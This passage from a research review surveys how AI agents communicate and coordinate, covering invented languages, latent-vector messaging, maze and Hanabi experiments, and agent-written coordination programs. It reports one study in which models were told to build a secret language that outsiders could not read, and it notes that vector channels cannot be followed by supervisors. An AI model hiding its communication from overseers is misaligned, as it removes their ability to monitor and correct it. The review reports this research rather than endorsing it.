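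Separate reward-trained runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following one another than separate supervised runs. This matters for independently developed agents because the runs developed different habits even when they started from the same model and trained on the same problems.

Larger models show related problems. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but reduced performance. They also cite Jose's 2025 finding that leading reasoning models sometimes wrote passages that people could not read, and did considerably worse when those passages were removed. Reasoning is harder to keep readable than messages are, because the model can earn its reward without anyone else understanding its reasoning.

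Models can also abandon ordinary words without further training. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had models that process both text and images play a game in which the sender had to describe one of ten pictures. GPT-4o often invented a word, such as "Surfdog", when it could use only one, but almost never did when it could use two or more.

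The researchers then told senders to invent a concise language. For pictures of flags, GPT-4o pairs reached 89 per cent accuracy with descriptions of about ten characters, against 79 per cent in ordinary English. Receivers that had not been told about the new language scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on scenes of coloured shapes.

In another condition, the sender had to make its language hard for outsiders to understand. A GPT-4o receiver with the sender's word list identified 98 per cent of the flags. A second receiver, which had no list but knew the sender was using a secret language, identified 71 per cent. A third, which took the messages for ordinary language, identified 53 per cent. Fifteen people scored 31 per cent on these messages and 85 per cent on ordinary English, so a second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a person when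 testing readability. Carmeli and colleagues asked for these languages, so the results show that the models can create them but not how often they do so unprompted.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing vocabulary before agents rely on it. The agents judge whether a term applies to each of a series of shared events, and then use only terms on which they rarely disagree. Repeating the test later can detect drift. The method reduced disagreement by 72 to 96 per cent in simulations and by 51 per cent between fine-tuned language models. An English speaker and the swapped scout would fail the test on "left" at once. But the scout and its old runner would pass, because the test checks only that agents agree on a word, not that they use it in its ordinary sense.

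### Sending numbers instead of words

Some researchers have language models communicate without words. As a model reads and writes, it stores lists of numbers for each token in a memory called the key-value cache, which it uses to produce the next token. One model can pass this cache to another, so the sender doesn't have to write a message token by token and the receiver doesn't have to read it. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) notes that deployed systems still use text because it is the one format every model shares.

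The reported gains can be large. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) trained a small adapter that translates one model's cache for another and sends a summary of what the receiver lacks. When the two models had different information, exact matches with the correct answer rose by 23 per cent, and communication was 8.5 times as fast as with text. In one setting, the method in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) beat text in at least 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair.

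Other comparisons favour text or find no difference. *HyLaT* (2026) combines vectors with text. Its all-text version was slightly more accurate but much slower. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which vectors matched text but never beat it. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a review of eighteen methods, concludes that vectors are most promising when the models are compatible and generating text takes a lot of computation.

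A better score does not prove that the receiver used the message. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied the replacement test to vectors by giving the receiver a message about a different problem. On hard mathematics problems, vector messages raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 15 points. Messages about the wrong problem raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points came from the content. On easier problems, receiving any message lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, while the right content raised it by 5.2, for a net change of −1 point. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) uses a similar test, shuffling which cache reaches which question.

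The replacement test works on vectors because it uses only the receiver's behaviour. The other two tests require readable messages. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, because vectors provide more bandwidth but bystanders can no longer follow the exchange. A person cannot take part either, and another company's agent would need a compatible model or a trained adapter to do so.

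*Draft-KV* (2026) tries to recover some readability by first training the system so that text can be reconstructed from the vectors, then training it on the task. A supervisor could compare that text with the sender's log. But as with LangGround's translations, the receiver acts on the vectors and may respond to something the text leaves out.

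## Dialogue between agents that have never met

Any two language models can exchange text without an adapter, even if rival companies built them. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether such agents can finish a task using only English when each holds part of the information. Nobody trains the agents for the task or to work with each other, so they have to work out how to do the task together through conversation.

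### A maze with half the map missing

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave pairs of language models a maze to solve together. Each agent received a text map with symbols for open cells, walls, the current position and the goal, but question marks hid about half the cells. Together, the two maps showed the whole maze. The agents moved through it together, one step at a time, and both had to agree on each step. The instructions gave them a phrase for announcing that they had reached the goal but no format for anything else, so they had to decide how to name a cell, who should propose moves and what to do when they disagreed.

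The main experiments used six-by-six mazes in which 30 per cent of the cells were walls and the route took seven to nine steps on average. The 32 models faced up to four kinds of test:

- One agent solves the maze from the full map.
- One agent solves it from the two partial maps, which adds the work of combining them.
- Two copies of the same model get one partial map each. Every model made 100 attempts, with a limit of 50 turns.
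- Two different models get one partial map each, with at least 50 attempts per pairing. Only selected models took part.

Because the agents could write however they liked, another model, gpt-4.1, read each transcript and extracted the moves they had agreed on. A program then tried many coordinate systems for those moves and kept the interpretation most favourable to the agents. When gpt-4.1 and two other models repeated the grading, the verdicts were mostly the same.

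The main score is

$$\frac{a-b}{a},$$

where $a$ is the length of the shortest route and $b$ is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

### The drop from solo to joint work

About half the models solved nearly every maze from the full map. About a third of them scored significantly lower when the map was split in two, even though a single agent had both parts. Almost every model then did reliably worse when it worked with a copy of itself. For example, gpt-4.1-mini can solve these mazes alone, but two copies of it reached the goal in only 1 per cent of attempts. Their average score was 0.39, so they usually got some of the way. The drop seemed largest for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones.

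The clearest exception was gpt-5. Two copies succeeded 97 per cent of the time, and the other attempts failed only because the grading program didn't recognise cell names like "r1c2".

Difficulty in communicating explains only part of the drop. A solo agent wrote out its whole route at once and could then review it, whereas a pair had to keep track of its position over many messages. Testing a single agent that had both maps but moved one step per turn would have separated the effect of tracking position from that of communicating, but the experiments did not include this test. The grading also lowered some pairs' scores. Two copies of claude-sonnet-4 sometimes split up to explore separately, which the program counted as failure although the rules did not clearly forbid it. The length of the conversations probably does not explain the drop, because they typically ended within 20 to 40 short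 messages.

### Which row is row 1?

In one failed exchange between two copies of grok-3, the first agent wrote cells as (row, column) without saying so, and the second used (column, row). The landmarks they were most likely to compare were the start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5). Both are the same in either order, so comparing them would not have revealed the mismatch.

A four-by-four grid illustrates such a mismatch. Suppose the sender counts rows from the top, starting at 1, and the receiver counts them from the bottom, starting at 0. Both count columns from the left, starting at 1.

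| Row of the grid | Sender's number | Receiver's number |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 |
| Second from top | 2 | 2 |
| Third from top | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 |

The sender writes "Row 1, column 3 is open", meaning a cell in the top row, but the receiver marks a cell in the third row from the top as open. If that cell was hidden on the receiver's map, nothing on the map contradicts the message.

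A spot check may not help either, because both agents use the number 2 for the same row. If they are standing in that row and agree to "move to row 3", the sender thinks they have gone down and the receiver thinks they have gone up. Requiring both to agree on every move doesn't prevent this, because they can agree on the words while meaning different rows.

A short exchange would fix this. The receiver asks, "Is your row 1 the top row?" The sender replies, "Yes, I number the rows 1 to 4 going down." The receiver says, "I'll use your numbers. The open cell is in the top row, two cells to the right of the start." If the start is in the top left corner and both can see it, the sender can check this description and confirm it.

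The receiver's confirmation is useful because it describes the cell in different words and ties it to a landmark on both maps. If the receiver had only answered "OK, row 1, column 3 is open", it would have repeated the sender's words without showing how it understood them.

Both agents use ordinary English correctly, and "row" means the same to both. But English has no fixed rule for where the counting starts, so they need a further convention. The grader's instructions in the maze experiment allow for two starting numbers, four starting corners and two orders of coordinates, which makes 16 numerical systems. All of them work equally well if the partners share one.

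The agents are thus in a similar position to Alice and Bob with the light in Cat and Dog, but they have the large advantage of being able to explain in English which row is row 1. Alice can't use the light to explain what "on" means. A common vocabulary lets strangers establish a common frame of reference, though they still have to ask and confirm to do so.

### Who speaks first

Strong models tended to do this work in their first message. In one opening, OpenAI's o3 gave the size of the grid, numbered the rows and columns from 0 to 5, explained the symbols and copied out its whole map with each row labelled. It then named the start and the goal, proposed a move and asked whether its partner's map showed that cell as open. In another opening, gpt-4.1-mini explained the symbols but proposed no coordinates and did not clearly state where the agents were.

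When these two models worked together, the result depended heavily on which one spoke first.

| First speaker | Second speaker | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

Davidson and colleagues think imitation explains much of this. When gpt-4.1-mini opened vaguely, o3 partly copied its style. o3 still suggested coordinates, but it planned one step at a time and did not try to share the full map. The weaker model, gpt-4.1-mini, copied o3's careful format when o3 began.

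When models from different companies were paired, the score also depended on which one began, and it was hard to predict from how each model scored with a copy of itself. Two copies of Google's gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.76 and two copies of Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4 scored 0.48. One of each scored 0.86 when the Google model began and 0.68 when the Anthropic model did. Two weak models from different companies, gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-4.1-mini, scored at most 0.32 together, less than either scored with a copy of itself. Pairs of different models were also more likely to disagree at some point than pairs of copies.

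To test the link between common reference and success, the researchers had language models label conversations from 53 pairings. The labels recorded whether the agents had agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and combined them, and how early they did so. Pairings that did more of this groundwork scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Planning several moves ahead was also associated with higher scores, but only when the agents had done the groundwork. The link between common reference and success remained after the researchers controlled for the strength of the models, but factors they did not control for could explain part of it.

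The remedy they tested, relay inference, gives more direct evidence. In it, o3 opened the conversation and a weak model then took its place. Even a single message from o3 substantially improved the results of gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Since o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote that message, it could not have given away the full route. Bringing o3 in later to help two weak models worked less well the longer they had already been talking. A firm could therefore save money by using an expensive model for the opening and a cheap one for the rest.

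### Sending probabilities instead of sentences

A follow-up, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* by Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), removes the free conversation. For each step of the maze, the agents take turns over four rounds, sending only a proposed move or a probability for each of the four possible moves. The last speaker's preferred move is the answer.

Probabilities can carry information that a bare proposal loses. Suppose Alice and Bob must choose between actions 1 and 0, and the chance that 1 is correct is

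$$0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3,$$

where each $b$ is +1 or −1. Alice sees $b_1$ and $b_3$, and Bob sees $b_2$. Let the values be +1, −1 and +1. Alice knows only that $b_1$ favours action 1, so she reports 0.70. Bob can add the second term and reports 0.55. From that number Alice works out $b_2$, adds the third term and reports 0.45, so the pair correctly chooses action 0.

If they could send only their preferred action, Alice would propose 1 and so would Bob, because 0.55 is still above one half. Alice would never learn $b_2$, and they would settle on the wrong action. In this example, exchanging only actions leads to the worse choice a quarter of the time.

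Bob's report is useful only if 0.55 means what Alice thinks it means. Forecasts are calibrated when events given a probability of 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. The language models' stated probabilities were not calibrated, and for three of the four models tested, exchanging probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves.

Shi and colleagues therefore used 100 mazes with known solutions to train a small network that corrected each report before the other agent received it. On 30 other mazes, correcting the reported probabilities at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds for all four models: GPT-5, the older GPT-4.1-mini and two small versions of GPT-5.4.

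Success rates were still far below those of small networks trained on the mazes. Some of the gain came from the layout of the mazes, which ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the trained correction. GPT-5 gained slightly more from the correction than from the rule.

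The researchers also let two of the models pass on their full responses as text, and success fell almost to zero, even though one of the models, GPT-5.4-nano, solved more than 85 per cent of the mazes alone from the full map. The experiment is a limited test of conversation, because the agents had only four rounds and failed a maze if they got any step wrong.

The corrected probabilities mostly avoid the problem of reference rather than solve it, because with a fixed list of moves nobody has to ask what "row 1" means. The correction also has to be learned from solved examples, which an agent meeting a stranger would not have. The correction does show that agents also need a shared interpretation of numbers, since an overconfident partner who says "70 per cent" may be right only 55 per cent of the time.

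### Have newer models closed the gap?

Some newer models do well on some tasks, but the gap has not closed in general. *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) tests whether three agents can defuse a bomb by cutting the right wire. One can see the bomb and speak but cannot hear. Another has the manual and can hear but can reply only with hand emoji. The third can cut wires but cannot see. When all three agents used the same model, success rates ranged from 20 per cent for Qwen-3.8-Flash to 86 per cent for Gemini-3.8-Flash.

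Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Luna solved 90 per cent of the puzzles when one agent had all the information and could cut the wires, but only 41 per cent as a team of three. The solo agent had to play round by round, as the team did, unlike the solo agent in the maze baseline, so stepwise play cannot explain the difference. The restricted channels can explain part of it, because the team had to agree on what the emoji meant as well as talk in English.

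One group of puzzles resembles the coordinate problem. The safe wire carries an engraved symbol with no common name, so one agent has to describe it well enough for another to find it in the manual. Gemini-3.8-Flash teams always succeeded, while Claude-Sonnet-5 teams succeeded 6 per cent of the time. The ranking is only a rough guide, because the researchers turned off extended reasoning for three models, including Claude-Sonnet-5. Turning it on raised Qwen-3.8-Flash's overall success rate from 20 to 60 per cent.

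The gap also appears when the agents can converse freely in English. In *Communicating about Space*, Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues (2026) showed two agents the same room from different positions and asked one of them a question that required both views. Gemini-3-Flash answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly when a single agent had both views and 68 per cent when two agents had to talk. The best model pair, two copies of Gemini-3-Pro, scored 72 per cent. Pairs of people scored 95 per cent on a subset of the questions.

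Nearly half of the errors in the best model's failed conversations concerned which objects the two views had in common. Agents mistook two different objects for the same one, or counted one object twice. Agents also swapped left and right when they adopted a partner's description, since "left" depends on where the speaker is standing. Extended reasoning helped the models match objects and judge distances, but it did not help with directions.

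In *GPTNT* by Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026), one agent sees a bomb and the other has the manual. None of the five models defused any of the ten bombs in real time, and two defused one each when the clock stopped while they wrote. Extended reasoning was off here too. *GPTNT* is also one of the few newer tests to pair different models, and these pairs spent more of the game communicating than pairs of the same model did. Most of the others used only copies of the same model, so they provide little evidence about agents from different developers, and none included the strongest models available in late 2026.

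Weak models often pass up chances to ask and confirm. Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PingEval*, gave pairs of players a fixed allowance of text, divided into 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. When one player had to identify a picture from the other's description, every model did worse with more turns, although more turns should never hurt because the players can spread the same message over several of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average when it could have used 16, even though the prompt told it to be sure before answering.

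Telling models to check more has had mixed results. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o, an older model, four puzzles, including guiding a partner through a map. They classified the failures and added one instruction for each type, such as to verify information or respond to feedback. Average success rose from 60.5 to 70.5 per cent. In the three-agent bomb game, however, GPT-5.6-Luna did no better after reading that a sign has no meaning until the team gives it one.

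## Coordinating through conventions written in words

Partners who can talk freely can ask each other which row is row 1. In some tasks, the rules forbid talking or events move too fast for it, so partners depend on conventions they settled beforehand. People often settle these in words, as when players in a casual football match agree who goes in goal before they start. An agent can use language in the same way, by starting with a text that describes how its partners behave instead of exchanging messages during the task.

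### What a hint means in Hanabi

Much of the research on this uses the card game Hanabi. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5, and the players try to play every colour in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards, which only the partner can see. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names one colour or one rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, spends one on each hint and gets one back for each discard. It scores a point for every card it plays correctly, up to 25, but three mistakes end the game with a score of 0.

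Players aren't allowed to say anything else, so a hint has to convey more than the fact it states. "These two cards are red" might mean "play one of them now" or "don't throw them away". Agents trained by self-play often settle on much stranger meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make the partner play the leftmost card.

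Human players on the website hanab.live have written down their conventions, which they call the H-group conventions. At Level 1, the most basic, a player who has to discard normally discards the "chop", the oldest card that no hint has touched. A hint that touches the chop may be a warning to keep that card, for example because it is the last copy of a card the team still needs. Any other hint is a request to play one particular card, usually the leftmost of those it has just touched.

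*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a worked example from the H-group documentation. The team has played red, green and blue up to 3, yellow up to 4 and purple up to 2. Alice hints "4", which touches only the second-oldest of Bob's five cards. His oldest card is the chop because no hint has touched it. Since Alice's hint misses the chop, she must be asking him to play the 4. The yellow 4 is already on the table and the purple 4 can't follow a purple 2, so Bob concludes that he holds a red, green or blue 4, any of which he can play. If the hint had touched his oldest card instead, he would also have to consider that the card might be the last purple 4, which he should keep.

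### Avoiding arbitrary codes without language

Other-play, the method that finds the 0.9 lever, tries to keep arbitrary codes out of training altogether. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest score $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Other-play instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged and $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy under one of them. Hu and colleagues do this by giving each agent its own random relabelling in every training game. In Hanabi, swapping the names of the colours leaves the game unchanged. A code in which "blue" means "play the leftmost card" then stops paying, because the partner may see the same hint as "red" or "green".

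The designer has to supply the relabellings, which are computationally hard to find, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Shuffling also doesn't help agents choose between two conventions when no relabelling turns one into the other. For example, colour hints could mean "play" and rank hints "keep", or the reverse, and shuffling the colours rules out neither.

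Off-belief learning, whose agents remove the wall in Cat and Dog, comes in levels. At level 1, an agent treats its partner's past moves as random, so a hint conveys only its literal content. At each higher level, it treats them as the moves of an agent from the level below. It can then infer intentions from hints, but only those that follow step by step from the literal content. Separately trained agents end up playing in nearly the same way. In tests by Chirra and colleagues, level 4 agents scored an average of 24.12 with copies of themselves and 23.76 with separately trained level 4 agents.

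Both methods can make agents compatible with others trained by the same rule. But people who play by the H-group conventions have agreed on details that no such rule would produce, so an agent must learn them some other way.

### Steering training with an instruction

In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) used a written instruction to choose among strategies that score equally well. They first tried their method, InstructRL, in a game with five balls, some worth +1 and the rest −1. Alice sees the values and says a number from 1 to 5. Bob, who is blindfolded, picks up a ball or ends the game. Each ball he picks up goes back on the table, now worth −1.

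The obvious strategy is for Bob to take whichever ball Alice names and to stop when she repeats a number. Ordinary reinforcement learning found strategies that earned just as much but linked her numbers to his choices arbitrarily. When the researchers added the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", all ten training runs produced the obvious strategy.

In Hanabi they wrote two instructions. One told the agent to play the cards whose colour its partner named, and the other told it to play the cards whose rank its partner named. A program then asked GPT-3.5 a yes-or-no question for each combination of the partner's last move and a possible reply. For example, if the partner has just said that cards A and C are red, should the agent play card A? "Yes" gives the reply $a$ a value $v_a$ of 1, and "no" gives it 0. The program turns these values into probabilities,

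$$p(a) = \frac{e^{\beta v_a}}{\sum_b e^{\beta v_b}},$$

and during training the agent favours the action with the highest

$$Q(a) + \lambda \log p(a),$$

where $Q(a)$ is its current estimate of future reward. The logarithms for a "yes" action and a "no" action always differ by $\beta$, so the instruction amounts to a bonus of $\lambda\beta$ for every action GPT-3.5 approves. A small bonus can settle the choice between two conventions that earn about the same without making the agent throw away many points. GPT-3.5 saw neither the rules nor the cards, so the agent still had to learn from reward how to play well. The researchers also reduced $\lambda$ as training went on.

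The instructed agents scored about 23.8 and 23.9 when paired with copies of themselves, about the same as agents trained without an instruction. They relied mainly on the kind of hint their instruction named. The instruction had to be present during training. Adding the bonus after training lowered an agent's score with copies of itself and barely improved its play with instructed partners.

Ten people then each played, in random order, with an ordinary agent, with one instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

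| Partner | Average score (± standard error) | Games lost through mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 9.8 ± 3.4 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.8 ± 3.2 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.7 ± 2.2 | 1 of 10 |

Training an agent to follow a strategy that is easy to put into words helped only when the person also read the instruction. Most of the benefit came from avoiding lost games, which score 0. In the games that teams finished without losing, the averages work out to 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8, so people who had not seen the instruction did nearly as well as those who had.

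Ten games per condition is a small sample, but the difference of almost 11 points between seeing and not seeing the instruction is nearly three times its standard error. It is less clear how much the special training contributed, because nobody played with the ordinary agent after reading a description of its habits. Such a description might have helped too, though it would have been harder to write, since the ordinary agent used both colour and rank hints to mark playable cards.

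### Two "natural" codes for one light

A language model can play a game from its written rules, without training on it. Hayler and colleagues tested how well models coordinate when the text gives the rules but no convention. In the game Cat and Dog, an unfamiliar pair does best by removing the wall for a guaranteed 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code for the light, but picked "on means cat", reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that the opposite code was the "natural convention", with the light warning of a dog.

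Several other models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, which gives Bob no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played well. They removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess as Bob when the light was their only information.

Small changes in wording altered the models' choices even though the payoffs stayed the same. The GPT models removed the wall more often when "red light" and "blue light" replaced "light on" and "light off". Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end it at once for 1 point. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent, and otherwise switched the light on for both animals.

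Models that wrote their whole policy as a program often paired animals and signals by order, with "cat" before "dog". But some put "on" first, while others put "off" first because they treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Cat and Dog was one of nine simple tasks, which also included crossing a fragile bridge and choosing matching levers. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, or of GPT-5.2, often failed in seven of them. In Cat and Dog, the Grok pairs failed in 53 per cent of games and the GPT-5.2 pairs in 9 per cent. The same kind of mistake appeared in a small Hanabi game with three colours and three ranks. The player receiving a hint often assumed that all the hinted cards were meant to be played, as under the H-group's Good Touch Principle, but the player giving the hint had not followed that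 rule.

### A short text of shared principles

Hayler and colleagues' remedy was to give both agents the same short text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Under this definition, each agent should avoid signals that would work just as well with other meanings, and divisions of labour that the partners could just as well reverse. The text does not set out a code for any particular game, so rival developers could agree on one like it before knowing which games their agents would face.

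The text reduced the failure rate in six of the nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. In Cat and Dog, it worked in every game, and every combination of four models from different companies scored 5. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games was much less reliable.

The text also made agents too cautious. In a ten-round game related to Cat and Dog, players can reveal the answer early, build a code from what they see and use it in later rounds. Without the text, Grok pairs averaged 95.8 points out of 100 and GPT-5.2 pairs averaged 82.7. With the text, both averaged exactly 50, the score for playing safe in every round. On the fragile bridge, where one agent has to go first, each Grok agent waited for the other, and failures rose from 14 to 30 per cent.

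An automatic search found a text about a third as long that worked better for Grok. It favours actions that would make sense if the partner interpreted them in any of several plausible ways. Neither text raised scores in the small version of Hanabi, where players need hints to carry some implied meaning. A general warning against arbitrary codes does not supply that meaning.

### Agents that test and revise their own programs

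Chirra, who also worked on that study, and colleagues then got much better results from newer models. They gave each model a description of a game, a place to write and run code, and two hours. The model wrote a policy as a program, tested it by having copies of it play together, and revised it. The researchers told the model to aim for a high score with programs that other agents had written independently, but it never encountered those programs while it worked. Each model did this six times, starting afresh from a differently worded prompt each time. The finished programs played without further help from the model.

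One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks prepare dishes together and sometimes only one can see what the customer ordered. The table gives the average scores when programs from separate runs of the same model played together, alongside the best score of any earlier method in the comparison.

| Kitchen | How the order can reach the other cook | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
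|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo, simple | By starting the dish | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo, wide | By starting the dish | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | By pressing a button that displays it | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | By pressing a button that displays it | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | By signals the cooks must work out during play | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | By signals the cooks must work out during play | 23 | 177 | 218 |

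In Yokai, players secretly inspect cards and move them to gather each colour into one group. In the nine-card version where players must remember what they saw, programs written by Fable averaged 6.9 when paired with one another, and those written by Astra averaged 6.5. Earlier methods scored close to zero, and pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games. Programs written by different models also worked well together in both games.

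In the test-time kitchens, the programs could adapt their codes during play. One of Fable's programs, written for the cook who can see the order, signals by placing markers on counters. If the pot stays empty for 20 steps after the signal is complete, or the partner begins with the wrong ingredient, the program tries a different pattern. Another, written for the cook who cannot see the order, assigns probabilities to 17 explanations of the partner's behaviour, including that the behaviour means nothing, and updates them as deliveries succeed or fail. Fable also wrote simulated partners with different codes to find weaknesses in its own program.

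Familiarity with the games probably does not explain the scores. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, but its programs beat every earlier method in all of them. The models also did well in two new kitchens that the researchers designed. However, the partners in all these tests were programs written by language models, which have learned from much of the same text and so may share habits.

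Better models account for part of the difference from the earlier study. Hayler and colleagues had each model write its program in a single attempt. When Chirra and colleagues imposed the same limit, GPT-6 Astra still beat the strongest earlier training method in nine of ten settings. Revision also helped, raising the average score between separate runs in 25 of 30 comparisons with a single attempt. But it could not make up for a weak model, and GPT-5.6 Luna's revised programs averaged only 4 when paired with one another in the wide test-time kitchen.

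The tasks also differed in feedback. Cooks can tell from a spoiled dish that they have misunderstood each other, whereas Cat and Dog ends after one guess. But feedback alone was not enough for the older models. In the ten-round game, programs written by different models averaged about 25 when paired with one another and 96 when paired with themselves, although playing safe would have earned 50.

Chirra and colleagues did not report how their agents play Cat and Dog, but Hayler and colleagues tested some newer models on it, having them choose each move directly. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74 per cent of the time at its highest reasoning setting and never at its lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11 per cent of the time, far less than the older GPT-5.2. A recent model may still risk relying on a code when it has only one round and no chance to revise its plan.

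### Two kinds of stand-in for human players

Adapting during play is riskier in Hanabi, where a team can lose all its points by misreading three hints. Chirra and colleagues therefore gave some of their agents the written Level 1 conventions, with worked examples. They tested the resulting programs with two kinds of bot. The first was the Will-Hanabi bot, which members of the Hanabi community wrote and the researchers set to follow the Level 1 rules.

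The second kind comes from Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained bots on 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, all between people using H-group conventions, and on a smaller set of three-player games. The bots first learned to predict each player's next move. Bots that only imitate play badly once a game reaches an unfamiliar position, and two copies of the two-player imitator scored 0 in 11 to 18 per cent of games. The researchers then trained the bots further by self-play, penalising them for departing from the imitator's choices. After this, the two-player bots scored 0 in at most one game in a thousand.

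Dizdarević and colleagues tested whether the bots still played like people by comparing them with records of human games left out of training. The two-player bots' first choice matched the human move 63 per cent of the time, and the human move was among their top four choices 95 per cent of the time. The bots also gave hints about as often as people did and knew a similar amount about the cards they played. Nobody had yet tested whether people find the bots realistic partners.

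A first attempt to use the written conventions with these bots had only modest success. Dizdarević and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a language model, choose every move itself. Across 100 two-player games, adding the conventions to its prompt raised its average score from 5.43 to 9.91, but the score hardly changed with three players. Off-belief learning, which used no text or human games, averaged 21.04 with the two-player bots.

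### Playing with and without the written conventions

The programs that newer models wrote did much better. The table gives average two-player scores from Chirra and colleagues' tests. "Other runs" means partners from separate runs of the same method.

| Agent | Written conventions? | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | No | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
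| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 19.09 | 17.75 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

The text greatly improved all four models' scores with the Will-Hanabi bot. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. Agents trained with off-belief learning are almost perfectly compatible with one another, but they scored only 5.19 with the bot, which follows its own written rules.

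Fable may have scored 14.87 without the text partly because it remembered some of the conventions. Four recent models scored 83 to 89 per cent when asked to recall the Level 1 conventions, but 42 to 75 per cent when asked to apply them to worked examples. The agents without the text therefore probably knew some of the conventions already, so the comparison may understate the value of knowing them.

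In three-player games, the text also led the programs to use the finesse, a move they almost never made without it. In a finesse, Alice gives a hint about a card in Carol's hand that Carol cannot play yet because the card before it is missing. Bob, who plays next, infers that he holds the missing card and plays it, although nobody has given him a hint about it. Carol can then play hers. GPT-6 Astra's programs gave the necessary hint in 0.35 per cent of suitable positions without the text and in 43 per cent with it. The whole sequence succeeded in 32 per cent of those positions, compared with 48 per cent for a team of Will-Hanabi bots.

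With the bots trained on human games, the text made little difference. Fable's score fell from 19.34 to 18.17 and Opus 5's also fell slightly, while the two GPT models' scores rose. Fable's drop is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

One likely reason is that the text describes these bots less well. The people they learned from used a mix of many H-group techniques that varied with their skill, and Level 1 covers only the basics. The bots may also cope better with unfamiliar conventions. They use the whole history of a game, so they can adjust when a partner seems to be following a different convention, whereas a partner that applies fixed rules may keep misreading the same hints. This would help explain why off-belief learning did so much better with them than with the Will-Hanabi bot.

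Weaker models sometimes could not turn the text into a working program. In self-play, GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 13.82 without the conventions and only 1.54 with them. Claude Sonnet 5's self-play average also fell, from 16.80 to 11.47, but its score with the Will-Hanabi bot more than doubled, from 6.02 to 12.79. Its programs evidently implemented enough of the conventions to interpret that bot's moves better.

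### Combining a written program with trained play

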